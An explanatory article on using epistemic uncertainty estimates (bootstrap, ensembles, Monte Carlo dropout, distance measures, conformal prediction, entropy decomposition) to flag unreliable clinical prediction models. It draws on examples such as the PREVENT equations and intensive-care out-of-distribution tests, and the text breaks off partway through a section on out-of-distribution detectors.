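# Using epistemic uncertainty to flag when a clinical decision support system should not be trusted

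## Clinical decision support and what a model does not know

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. These systems range from short equations on a web page to neural networks that read scans or hospital records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which functions fall outside that category. Many systems learn from the records of past patients, so their output is most doubtful for a patient who resembles few of them. This kind of doubt is called epistemic uncertainty, and researchers have proposed measuring it and using it to warn clinicians.

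PREVENT, a widely used set of equations that the American Heart Association developed in 2023, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these groups made up less than 3% of the sample behind the equations but about 6% of the US population. Race is not an input, so a doctor who enters a Filipino patient's values gets the same percentage as for a white patient with the same values, with no indication that the sample included few people from the Filipino patient's group.

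The size of the error depends on the patient's group. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, checked the equations against the records of 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. For disease of the arteries, each extra percentage point of predicted risk went with about one extra point of observed risk among Asian Indian patients, but only 0.77 among Chinese and 0.71 among Filipino patients, whose risk the equation therefore tended to overstate. Yan and colleagues still judge that PREVENT performs well across these groups, and it did better than the older equations it was meant to replace. However, the screen does not show a Filipino patient's doctor that the predicted risk tends to be too high for that group.

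### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of doubt

A confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its answer, such as 0.95 for pneumonia on a chest X-ray. People usually read a score near 0 or 1 as a sure answer and a score near 0.5 as an unsure one.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a stated 20% risk of a heart attack, for example, about 20 should have one. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poor calibration. When researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence on new patients, those with a stated five-year risk of 20% had an actual risk somewhere between 25% and 45%.

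Even a perfectly calibrated model leaves uncertainty about what will happen to a patient. Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient's risk of dying within five years at 30%. About 30 of every 100 such patients will die in that time, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model is trained on, because patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes.

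Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 30% estimate itself. It comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) traces it to several sources. The training sample is finite, and another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different model. The developers chose one type of model and one set of inputs out of many. Hospitals also differ in how they measure things and whom they treat. Riley and colleagues use the term only for the effect of the finite sample, which is the easiest part to calculate.

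Adding more patients to the training data does not always fix a model's poor performance for an underrepresented group. In 2019 DeepMind built a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of US military veterans, 94% of them men. A University of Michigan team rebuilt parts of the model and found that it did worse for women, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. Adding data from Michigan's more balanced patients narrowed the gap between men and women there but widened it among the veterans. The team ruled out sample size as the explanation and suspected differences in how veterans' hospitals treat men and women.

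A patient or image unlike the training data is out-of-distribution. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a program that locates organs on MRI scans being given a scan of a person with situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored left to right. Guidelines sometimes recommend using a model on patients unlike those it was built for. The older US cardiovascular risk equations, which PREVENT was designed to improve on, exist only for non-Hispanic white and Black people, and guidelines recommend the white version for Hispanic patients unless they have known or suspected African ancestry (*Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk estimation*).

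The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A 50% risk estimated from thousands of similar patients is useful even though the outcome remains uncertain, but the same estimate based on no similar patients is close to a guess. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that clinicians can still use a noisy prediction, but that they should disregard one without evidence behind it, or the software should mark or hide it. A confidence score alone does not separate the two cases. Neural networks often make high-confidence predictions for patients unlike those in their training data, so the score may look most reassuring where it has the least support.

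### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration is measured across groups of patients, so a model can appear well calibrated overall and still be wrong about a small subgroup. In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease. For 970 of them, who come from well-represented groups, the figure is right, and 194 have the disease. The other 30 come from a group that is rare in the training data. Their true risk is 40%, and 12 have the disease. The total is 206 patients, or 20.6%, so the model looks nearly perfect on a calibration chart even though its figure for the 30 is half their true risk. Separate charts for each group would expose the error, but only if someone thinks to check the right group and has enough patients in it.

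One way to estimate the uncertainty in a single patient's predicted risk is to rebuild the model many times on slightly different data and see how much the prediction changes. Kompa and colleagues did this with a public dataset on heart disease. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, fitted the same kind of simple statistical model to each, and recorded the 1,000 predicted risks for each of two patients. The patients had similar mean risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter around their mean, was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second.

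If the estimates follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true, about 95% of them lie between 40% and 70% for the 55% patient and between 34% and 96% for the 65% patient. The second patient's estimate could have been anything from a moderate risk to near certainty, depending on which past patients were in the data, and the mean alone doesn't show this. Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient as needing more information before a decision.

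Whether the spread should change the decision depends on the doctor's threshold for treatment. Suppose the doctor treats anyone above 80%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, almost none of the estimates for the 55% patient exceed that threshold, but about a sixth of those for the 65% patient do, so only the 65% patient's recommendation is shaky. If the threshold is 50%, about a quarter of the estimates for the 55% patient fall below it, compared with a sixth for the 65% patient. The 55% patient now has the greater risk of a wrong decision despite the narrower spread, which a flag based only on the width of the spread would miss.

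The patient's circumstances matter as well. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. At 85, with several other illnesses, he might reasonably skip the biopsy. A healthy man of 40 with the same estimate and interval might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

Refitting one kind of model to resamples of one dataset captures only the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the finite sample. Barreñada and colleagues tried to measure how much this leaves out. Their models estimated whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from six inputs, including age, tumour size and a blood marker. They varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). Combined with repeated sampling, these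 variations produced 59,400 models, each of which they applied to the same 100 patients.

When only the sample varied and each model had 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points on average, and for one patient nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. With a 10% risk of cancer as the threshold for treating a tumour as suspicious, which is a common choice, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority. Yet the models' mean AUROC stayed at about 0.93, and their average calibration was also similar. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

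The 39 points probably overstate the disagreement among models that a hospital would consider using. Some of the models had AUROCs as low as 0.83, and some were badly calibrated. The large training sets were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. On the other hand, all the models used the same six inputs, whereas real developers would have chosen different ones. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, an earlier analysis of heart-risk prediction in English primary care, also found that modelling choices changed individual risks considerably and that the usual performance measures did not detect this. If its results are extrapolated to England, up to 3.8 million people could be wrongly classed as needing statins, depending on the model.

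A model can improve results across a population even when its estimate for any one person is very uncertain, so Barreñada and colleagues do not want doctors to give these models up. But their result implies a limit on uncertainty warnings, because an uncertainty estimate made by resampling one hospital's data cannot account for another hospital measuring tumours differently.

### Automation bias

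This matters because clinicians often fail to spot a bad recommendation by themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 test cases had a wrong one, a far higher rate than in real use. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but does not measure how often it occurs in a clinic.

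Training in AI does not seem to remove automation bias. In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. About 70% of the physicians chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

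Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. The problem may lie more in how people take advice when they are unsure than in deference to machines. If so, telling them how far to trust the advice should help.

### Three forms of warning

An uncertainty flag is a signal that the model may be unreliable for a particular patient. It is shown with a recommendation or instead of one, and it can take three forms.

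One option is to show a number or warning beside the recommendation. CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury, already does this. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. A rival calculator, IMPACT, gives only a single figure. Since many people find intervals hard to interpret, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose reporting how many similar patients the prediction effectively rests on, assuming the model is correct. A doctor may find "this estimate rests on about eight patients like yours" easier to understand than a wide interval.

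Software can also express uncertainty by listing several possible answers, such as "melanoma or benign mole" instead of "melanoma". Conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to build such lists, can ensure that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. That rate is an average across all patients and may be lower for unusual ones. A long list can reflect either kind of doubt, because the model may have been trained on too few similar lesions or the diagnoses may look alike.

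The software can also withhold a recommendation unless the model's output is judged reliable. This is called selective prediction, and the sepsis system COMPOSER is an example used in hospitals. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, withholding any prediction that effectively rests on fewer than ten patients. Withholding is the strongest protection against automation bias, since clinicians cannot follow advice they never see, but it also removes advice that would have been right. Kompa and colleagues favour a softer version, in which the system formally abstains and flags the case for human review but may still display its output.

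### What a flag has to achieve

The evidence addresses two questions. The first is whether the system flags the patients for whom the model is wrong. Flagging every patient would catch every error but be useless, so false alarms matter as much as misses. It is also not obvious what counts as wrong. If a patient with a 20% risk has a heart attack, the model may have made no mistake, and we should not expect any measure of epistemic uncertainty to identify that patient in advance. Researchers can study this first question using stored records, without involving a clinician.

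The other question is whether clinicians decide better when they see the flag. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Even an accurate flag can fail to achieve this if busy clinicians ignore it, or if it makes them distrust good advice as well as bad. A clinician who heeds the flag still has to decide without the model's help, and the patient may differ as much from those the clinician has treated as from those in the model's training data. Researchers cannot settle these questions with stored records and need experiments with clinicians or studies of systems in use.

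## How a model's ignorance is measured

To flag epistemic uncertainty, a system needs a numerical estimate of it for each patient. Most methods make several versions of a model and measure how much their predictions for the patient differ. The versions should agree when the training data include many similar patients and differ more when they include few, because the data then constrain the prediction less. Other methods measure how far the patient is from the training data, or use the model's performance on past patients to build a set of possible answers.

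### Refitting on resampled patients

The bootstrap, which Kompa and colleagues used on the heart disease data, approximates collecting a new training sample many times, which developers can rarely do. Suppose a developer has the records of 500 patients. The developer draws 500 records from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The developer then rebuilds the model from this resample, repeating every step, including the choice of inputs, and notes its prediction for the patient in question. After 1,000 rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the predictions serves as an uncertainty interval.

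Riley and colleagues show how much this interval depends on the amount of training data. They built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them, and refitted each 10,000 times. The model built from 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Only 35 of the 500 had died, too few for a precise estimate.

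Resampling can also change the estimate itself. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is 5% or more. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. The average of the resampled predictions, which they consider more accurate, is 4.7%, so he would not. The example mainly shows that a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision for a patient near a threshold.

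The bootstrap works with any type of model, but refitting a large neural network 1,000 times takes too much computation for most developers. For simple regression models, a standard formula gives an approximate interval without refitting. A Bayesian model also avoids refitting, because it outputs a range of risks, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that predicts whether patients starting chemotherapy will need acute care. It flagged patients whose interval included the 20% treatment threshold as needing more information.

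A hospital cannot compute an interval for a new patient from the finished equation alone. It also needs one of the following: the 1,000 refitted models, the original data, or a table of the errors in the equation's coefficients. Developers seldom provide any of these.

The bootstrap assumes that the training data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model, and it holds the developer's other choices fixed. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, most of the spread among models trained on 10,000 patients came from factors the bootstrap holds fixed, such as the type of model and the source hospital. The researchers also trained models on 400 and 2,000 patients. The table gives the average width of the middle 95% of a patient's estimates and the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about treatment.

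| Training patients per model | Spread, only the sample varied | Spread, everything varied | Dissenting models, only the sample varied | Dissenting models, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

A standard calculation put the minimum sample for this model at 359 patients. A developer with 400 would have met the accepted requirement and still had an average spread of 22 points from sampling alone. With 25 times as many patients, the spread from sampling fell by four fifths, but the spread from all sources fell by only 7 points. A bootstrap interval is therefore most reassuring for models built on very large datasets, where it omits the largest share of the uncertainty.

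### Ensembles of neural networks

Developers cannot refit a large network 1,000 times, so they usually train a handful, called an ensemble. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random settings. They fit the training patients about equally well but can disagree on patients unlike any in the training data. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

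*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the tests of these methods. An ensemble commonly has five networks, which need five times the computing, memory and storage of a single network, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Ensembles have consistently beaten most alternatives in independent comparisons, although their lead narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks properly. Some versions need fewer resources because the members share most of one network. In one popular design, the members were nearly identical, so their predictions differed little.

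Using disagreement this way assumes that networks trained from different random starts differ in the same way as the range of models that are plausible given the data, which they may not. All five networks share the same records, inputs and diagnostic labels, so if a hospital has consistently mislabelled a type of fracture, all five will learn that mistake and agree on it.

### Monte Carlo dropout

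Many neural networks use dropout during training, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step so that the trained network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are on when the network makes a prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random. The software runs the same patient's record through the network many times, each time with different units off, and measures how much the predictions vary.

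*Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020), an early clinical comparison, used 100 such runs to predict deaths in intensive care. The method takes much less computation to set up than an ensemble because the developer trains only one network, but each prediction takes 100 runs instead of one.

The amount of variation depends on the dropout rate, which developers normally choose to stop the network from memorising its training data. Changing the rate changes the apparent uncertainty even when the training data stay the same. The thinned-out networks are also similar to one another. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and generally perform worse than ensembles when the data change.

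### Distance from the training data

One can also measure how unusual the patient is, without using the prediction. A simple measure is how many standard deviations each of the patient's values is from the average. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between measurements. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each unremarkable among adults, but the combination is rare, so the patient's Mahalanobis distance is large.

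Meijerink and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild the record from them. It learns to rebuild records like those in its training data, so a large error in rebuilding suggests an unfamiliar patient. Their records had 714 values per intensive care stay, and the autoencoder was better than their ensembles at identifying types of patient they had left out of training.

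Another approach measures distance using the internal numbers into which the prediction network converts the patient's data. This needs only one run of the network per patient. However, the network can convert very different patients' data into nearly the same numbers, and no later calculation can then tell those patients apart. Developers can limit this problem with spectral normalization, which restricts how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found that spectral normalization improved the uncertainty estimates of methods that depend on one network's internal numbers, but made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

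All distance measures assume that the model becomes less reliable as patients become more unusual. A patient may be unusual in a way that has no bearing on the diagnosis, which produces a false alarm. Distance can also fail to raise an alarm when it should, as Wizgall and colleagues showed in an experiment with wine. They trained models on the chemistry of white wines and tested whether various uncertainty measures could pick out red ones. Mahalanobis distance did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. An ensemble did best, at 0.67, but several other measures that had done well before were also close to chance. A classifier trained on both colours still reached 0.95, so the chemical data did contain enough information to tell these wines apart.

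### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can be added to any finished model. It needs a calibration set, a group of past patients whose correct diagnoses are known and whose data the developer did not use for training. In an invented example, a model gives probabilities for three diagnoses of a skin lesion: melanoma, a benign mole and a keratosis, which is a harmless growth. Each of nine calibration patients gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80.

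Suppose the clinic wants sets of diagnoses that contain the correct one at least 80% of the time. The rule is to add 1 to the number of calibration patients, multiply by 0.8 and round up. Here that gives 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.55. A new patient's set therefore includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.55 or lower, which means a probability of at least 0.45. For 90%, the rule gives 9. The ninth-lowest score is 0.80, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

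| New patient | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | 80% set | 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Melanoma, mole | Melanoma, mole |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Empty | All three |

An empty set never contains the correct diagnosis, so it counts towards the 20% of misses the clinic has accepted. It can still be a useful flag, because it means every diagnosis on the list fits this patient worse than the correct diagnosis fitted most past patients. A very large set means the program can rule out very little. Patient 3 gets an empty set at one accepted miss rate and a full set at the other, so the same problem can produce either result, and software could send both kinds of case for human review.

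The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient and the calibration patients are statistically interchangeable, as if the new patient had been picked at random from all ten. The new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls in the first eight 80% of the time. A new scanner, a change in which patients doctors refer, or a disease missing from the calibration set breaks this assumption, so the guarantee is least likely to hold for the patients who most need a flag. The software still produces sets that look the same, but they may contain the correct diagnosis less than 80% of the time.

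The method requires negligible computation, and its main requirement is calibration patients. A 95% rate requires at least 19. Nine are too few because the rule would require a tenth score.

The model's mistakes also carry over into the sets. If a lesion is of a type that was not in the training data and the model gives "mole" a probability of 0.98, the set will contain only "mole" and the doctor will get no warning.

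### Splitting the total into two parts

With several models, there is a standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. The calculation has three steps:

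- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction.
- The aleatoric part is the average of the models' separate entropies.
- The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Information theorists call the epistemic part mutual information. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the patient's outcome from learning which model is right.

Suppose five models predict the risk of a complication for two patients. Patient A's predictions are 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51. Patient B's are 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.50.

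| | Average risk | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.999 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Patient B | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |

For patient A, every model gives roughly even odds, so each has an entropy of almost 1 bit and almost none of the total entropy is epistemic. For patient B, four of the models give fairly confident but conflicting predictions. Their entropies are only 0.29 or 0.47 bits, and the disagreement accounts for half of the total. A screen showing only the average risk would display 50% for both patients.

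The total is also 1 bit for both, so a flag based on the total would treat them alike. Meijerink and colleagues measured their ensembles' uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction, which is the total uncertainty. They found that ensembles were poor at picking out unfamiliar patients, but this does not show how well the epistemic part would have done.

If variance is used instead of entropy, the epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions, which is 0.0002 for patient A and 0.145 for patient B, out of a total of 0.25 for each. When models predict a quantity, such as days in hospital, each model gives a mean and a variance. The aleatoric part is then the mean of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means.

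### Why both parts tend to peak at middling risks

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the risk of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs after radiotherapy to the chest, from a CT scan taken before treatment and the planned radiation dose. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 in patients from a New York health system and 0.86 in patients from a multi-hospital trial. In both groups, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were highest for patients with a predicted risk near 50% and fell as the risk approached 0 or 100%.

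Some of this pattern is expected from the usual formulas, which divide total entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Neither part can exceed the total, which is 0.29 bits when the average predicted risk is 5% and 1 bit when it is 50%. A flag triggered above a fixed level of epistemic uncertainty will therefore tend to pick out patients at middling risk, whom a doctor could already identify from the predicted risk itself.

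The same arithmetic can understate serious differences between models' risk estimates for low-risk patients. Suppose five models estimate the risk that patient C's ovarian tumour is malignant at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. The highest estimate is nine times the lowest, and the estimates fall on both sides of the 10% treatment threshold. Yet the epistemic part is 0.03 bits, about a sixteenth of patient B's, so a flag set to catch patients like B would miss patient C.

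Yang and colleagues also tried adding a CT scan taken after treatment. The AUROC in the New York patients rose to 0.95, epistemic uncertainty fell by about 40%, and aleatoric uncertainty fell by 40 to 45%. Aleatoric uncertainty could fall because it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Two patients with identical scans before treatment can have different scans afterwards, and the later scan explains some of what previously looked like chance. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

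The fall in epistemic uncertainty is harder to interpret because the researchers added a scan, not more patients. With the scan, the model may just have moved many predictions away from 50%, which tends to shrink both parts of the uncertainty.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Critics argue that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often measure nearly the same thing. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues compared many methods on image recognition. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. As a result, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, aleatoric estimates recognised out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic estimates, which are meant for that task,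 and epistemic estimates predicted noise in human labels about as well as aleatoric ones.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace some of this overlap to the small number of models. With only a few models, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are mathematically impossible. If five models give a patient an average risk of 2%, epistemic uncertainty is largest when four predict 0% and the fifth predicts 10%. The total is then 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot exceed about a third of the total, however little the models have learned about such patients. With 50 models and the same average, one could predict 100% and the rest 0%, making all the uncertainty epistemic.

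This matters in medicine because many of the risks that doctors care about are low. It also affects large networks, which tend to make more confident predictions. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their image networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, although the largest networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share again. A hospital that replaces its model with a larger one therefore cannot assume that the old flagging threshold still works.

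Researchers also dispute whether the formula measures the right thing, even with unlimited models. Lisa Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 that mutual information lacks several properties one would want from a measure of ignorance, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). For example, it is not highest under complete ignorance. If the predictions of many models are spread evenly over all risks from 0 to 100%, the epistemic part is about 0.28 bits, but if half the models predict 0% and the other half 100%, it is 1 bit. This difference is defensible, because finding out which models are right would settle the outcome in the second case but usually not in the first. But a doctor who wants to know whether the model has any basis for its prediction might well consider the first case worse.

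Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. A medical version of the argument might involve a drug that cures either every carrier of a certain gene variant or none, when nobody knows which and the training data contain no carriers. For a carrier, the formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. Records of another million non-carriers would not reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but a single carrier's record would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

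One could reply that "more data" was never meant so literally, and that epistemic uncertainty is whatever some kind of data could reduce. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but argues that software often follows the literal reading, for example by requesting more data from the usual source when uncertainty is high. If a hospital's model is uncertain about children because it was trained on adults, another year of adult records will not help.

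Young's findings about ensembles are a bigger problem for uncertainty flags because they concern what the software computes. When the data contain no information about a question, the best single prediction is a hedge, such as 50%, and well-trained models can all arrive at it. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem of this kind, where the true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.53 bits. The ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Patient A's five predictions could therefore match whether the training data included thousands of similar patients or none.

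That experiment applies most directly to models trained across many simulated problems. For networks trained once on a single dataset, which is closer to current clinical practice, Young analyses a simplified linear model. Disagreement in that model depends on the chosen size of the random starting values. Doubling that size quadruples the variance between models, even with the same patients and data. Real ensembles probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so their disagreement may still carry information, but its absolute size means little unless someone has checked it against actual errors.

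### Replies to the critics

Some correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is legitimate. Patients with complicated illnesses may be both rarer in the data and harder to predict, and accurate estimates would then rise together. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) makes this point formally, but adds that a method that fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all would also produce a high correlation. Correlation alone therefore cannot show whether a method separates them.

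Wizgall and colleagues avoided the problem by building tests with known answers. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known rules with known amounts of noise, which let them calculate the true uncertainty for every case. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the rules still consistent with the data, its true value had an average correlation of 0.42 with the true aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation between the estimated values was 0.07 lower than the true correlation for a standard ensemble, 0.08 higher for Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.58 higher for one method based on decision trees. The two kinds of uncertainty do overlap, but for the most common methods the overlap is smaller than the raw correlations suggest.

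The 17 methods in the comparison differed widely in accuracy. The correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part it ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, using a broader definition that also includes the model's own error:

epistemic uncertainty = spread of the plausible answers + (average plausible answer − model's prediction)².

The squared term is large when a model is too simple or badly trained. Every method estimated the spread better than the whole sum. All methods based on disagreement share this weakness, because several copies of an unsuitable model can agree closely on a wrong answer.

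These tests covered only predictions of quantities, but most of the clinical examples involve yes-or-no outcomes or a choice of diagnosis. The limits that Christensen and colleagues found apply to the entropy formula for both of these kinds of prediction, so they remain a problem for small ensembles.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for several different ideas, and proposes starting instead from the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong. An influential introduction to the subject, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), also notes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. But doctors often have time to order another test, which might help patient A, or consult a colleague who has treated similar cases, which might help patient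 B. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty helps them choose between these options, even if the estimates are rough.

Barreñada and colleagues' count of dissenting models is one measure based on the decision. It would flag patient C, whom the entropy formula nearly misses, because two of the five models put that patient's risk below the 10% threshold. But if the threshold for patients A and B is 50%, two of the five models also put each of their risks below it, so the count is the same for all three. The disagreement hardly matters for patient A, since every model puts the risk within two percentage points of the threshold and either decision is reasonable, but for patient B one decision could be a serious mistake. A useful flag would have to account for both how many models disagree about the decision and how far apart their predictions are.

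## Tests on unfamiliar patients and new diseases

To test whether a measure of epistemic uncertainty identifies unfamiliar patients, researchers need patients they know are unfamiliar to the model. They usually get them by leaving a group, such as everyone with epilepsy, out of the training data. They then run the trained model on that group and on a test set of ordinary patients. If the measure works, uncertainty should be higher for the group that was left out.

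Researchers score the result with an AUROC, which here is the chance that the model is more uncertain about a random patient from the removed group than about a random ordinary patient. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident about the removed group than about ordinary patients, so a flag based on uncertainty would pick out the wrong people.

### Withheld groups in intensive care

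In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran this test on many methods. They used two public databases of intensive care in the United States: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 usable stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many hospitals. The models used 588 numbers summarising the first 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 13% did.

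The researchers worked with medical professionals to choose groups that a real model's training data might lack. They withheld patients by sex, ethnicity (Black or white) and type of admission (planned or emergency). They also withheld patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders or certain kinds of high blood pressure, as well as newborns in the Boston data.

The comparison covered logistic regression, single neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble. Where a method produced several predictions per patient, the researchers tested both total uncertainty and mutual information, which estimates the epistemic part that Meijerink and colleagues' earlier study had left out. They also tested an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a related statistical method. Both estimate how typical a patient's record is without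 using the model's prediction.

Newborns were the only withheld group that the methods could pick out, and they differed from the training patients on a larger share of measurements than any other group. No method reliably separated the other withheld groups from ordinary patients, though the autoencoder and PPCA did less badly than the prediction models on some groups, such as planned admissions. Poor prediction was not the cause, since nearly all the models predicted deaths well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85.

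In another test, the researchers picked one measurement at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, as a software bug might. Larger factors should have made the altered records easier to detect, but for most of the prediction models the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the factor grew. The exceptions were the Bayesian network, which was poor at predicting deaths, and an "anchored" ensemble, whose training pulls each network towards a different random starting point. The autoencoder and PPCA also passed the test.

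### Near and far groups

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, responded to these failures by advising developers not to rely on the prediction model's own uncertainty. They recommended a separate detector that learns what the training records look like, and they set out how to choose one. Developers should test it on three kinds of patient:

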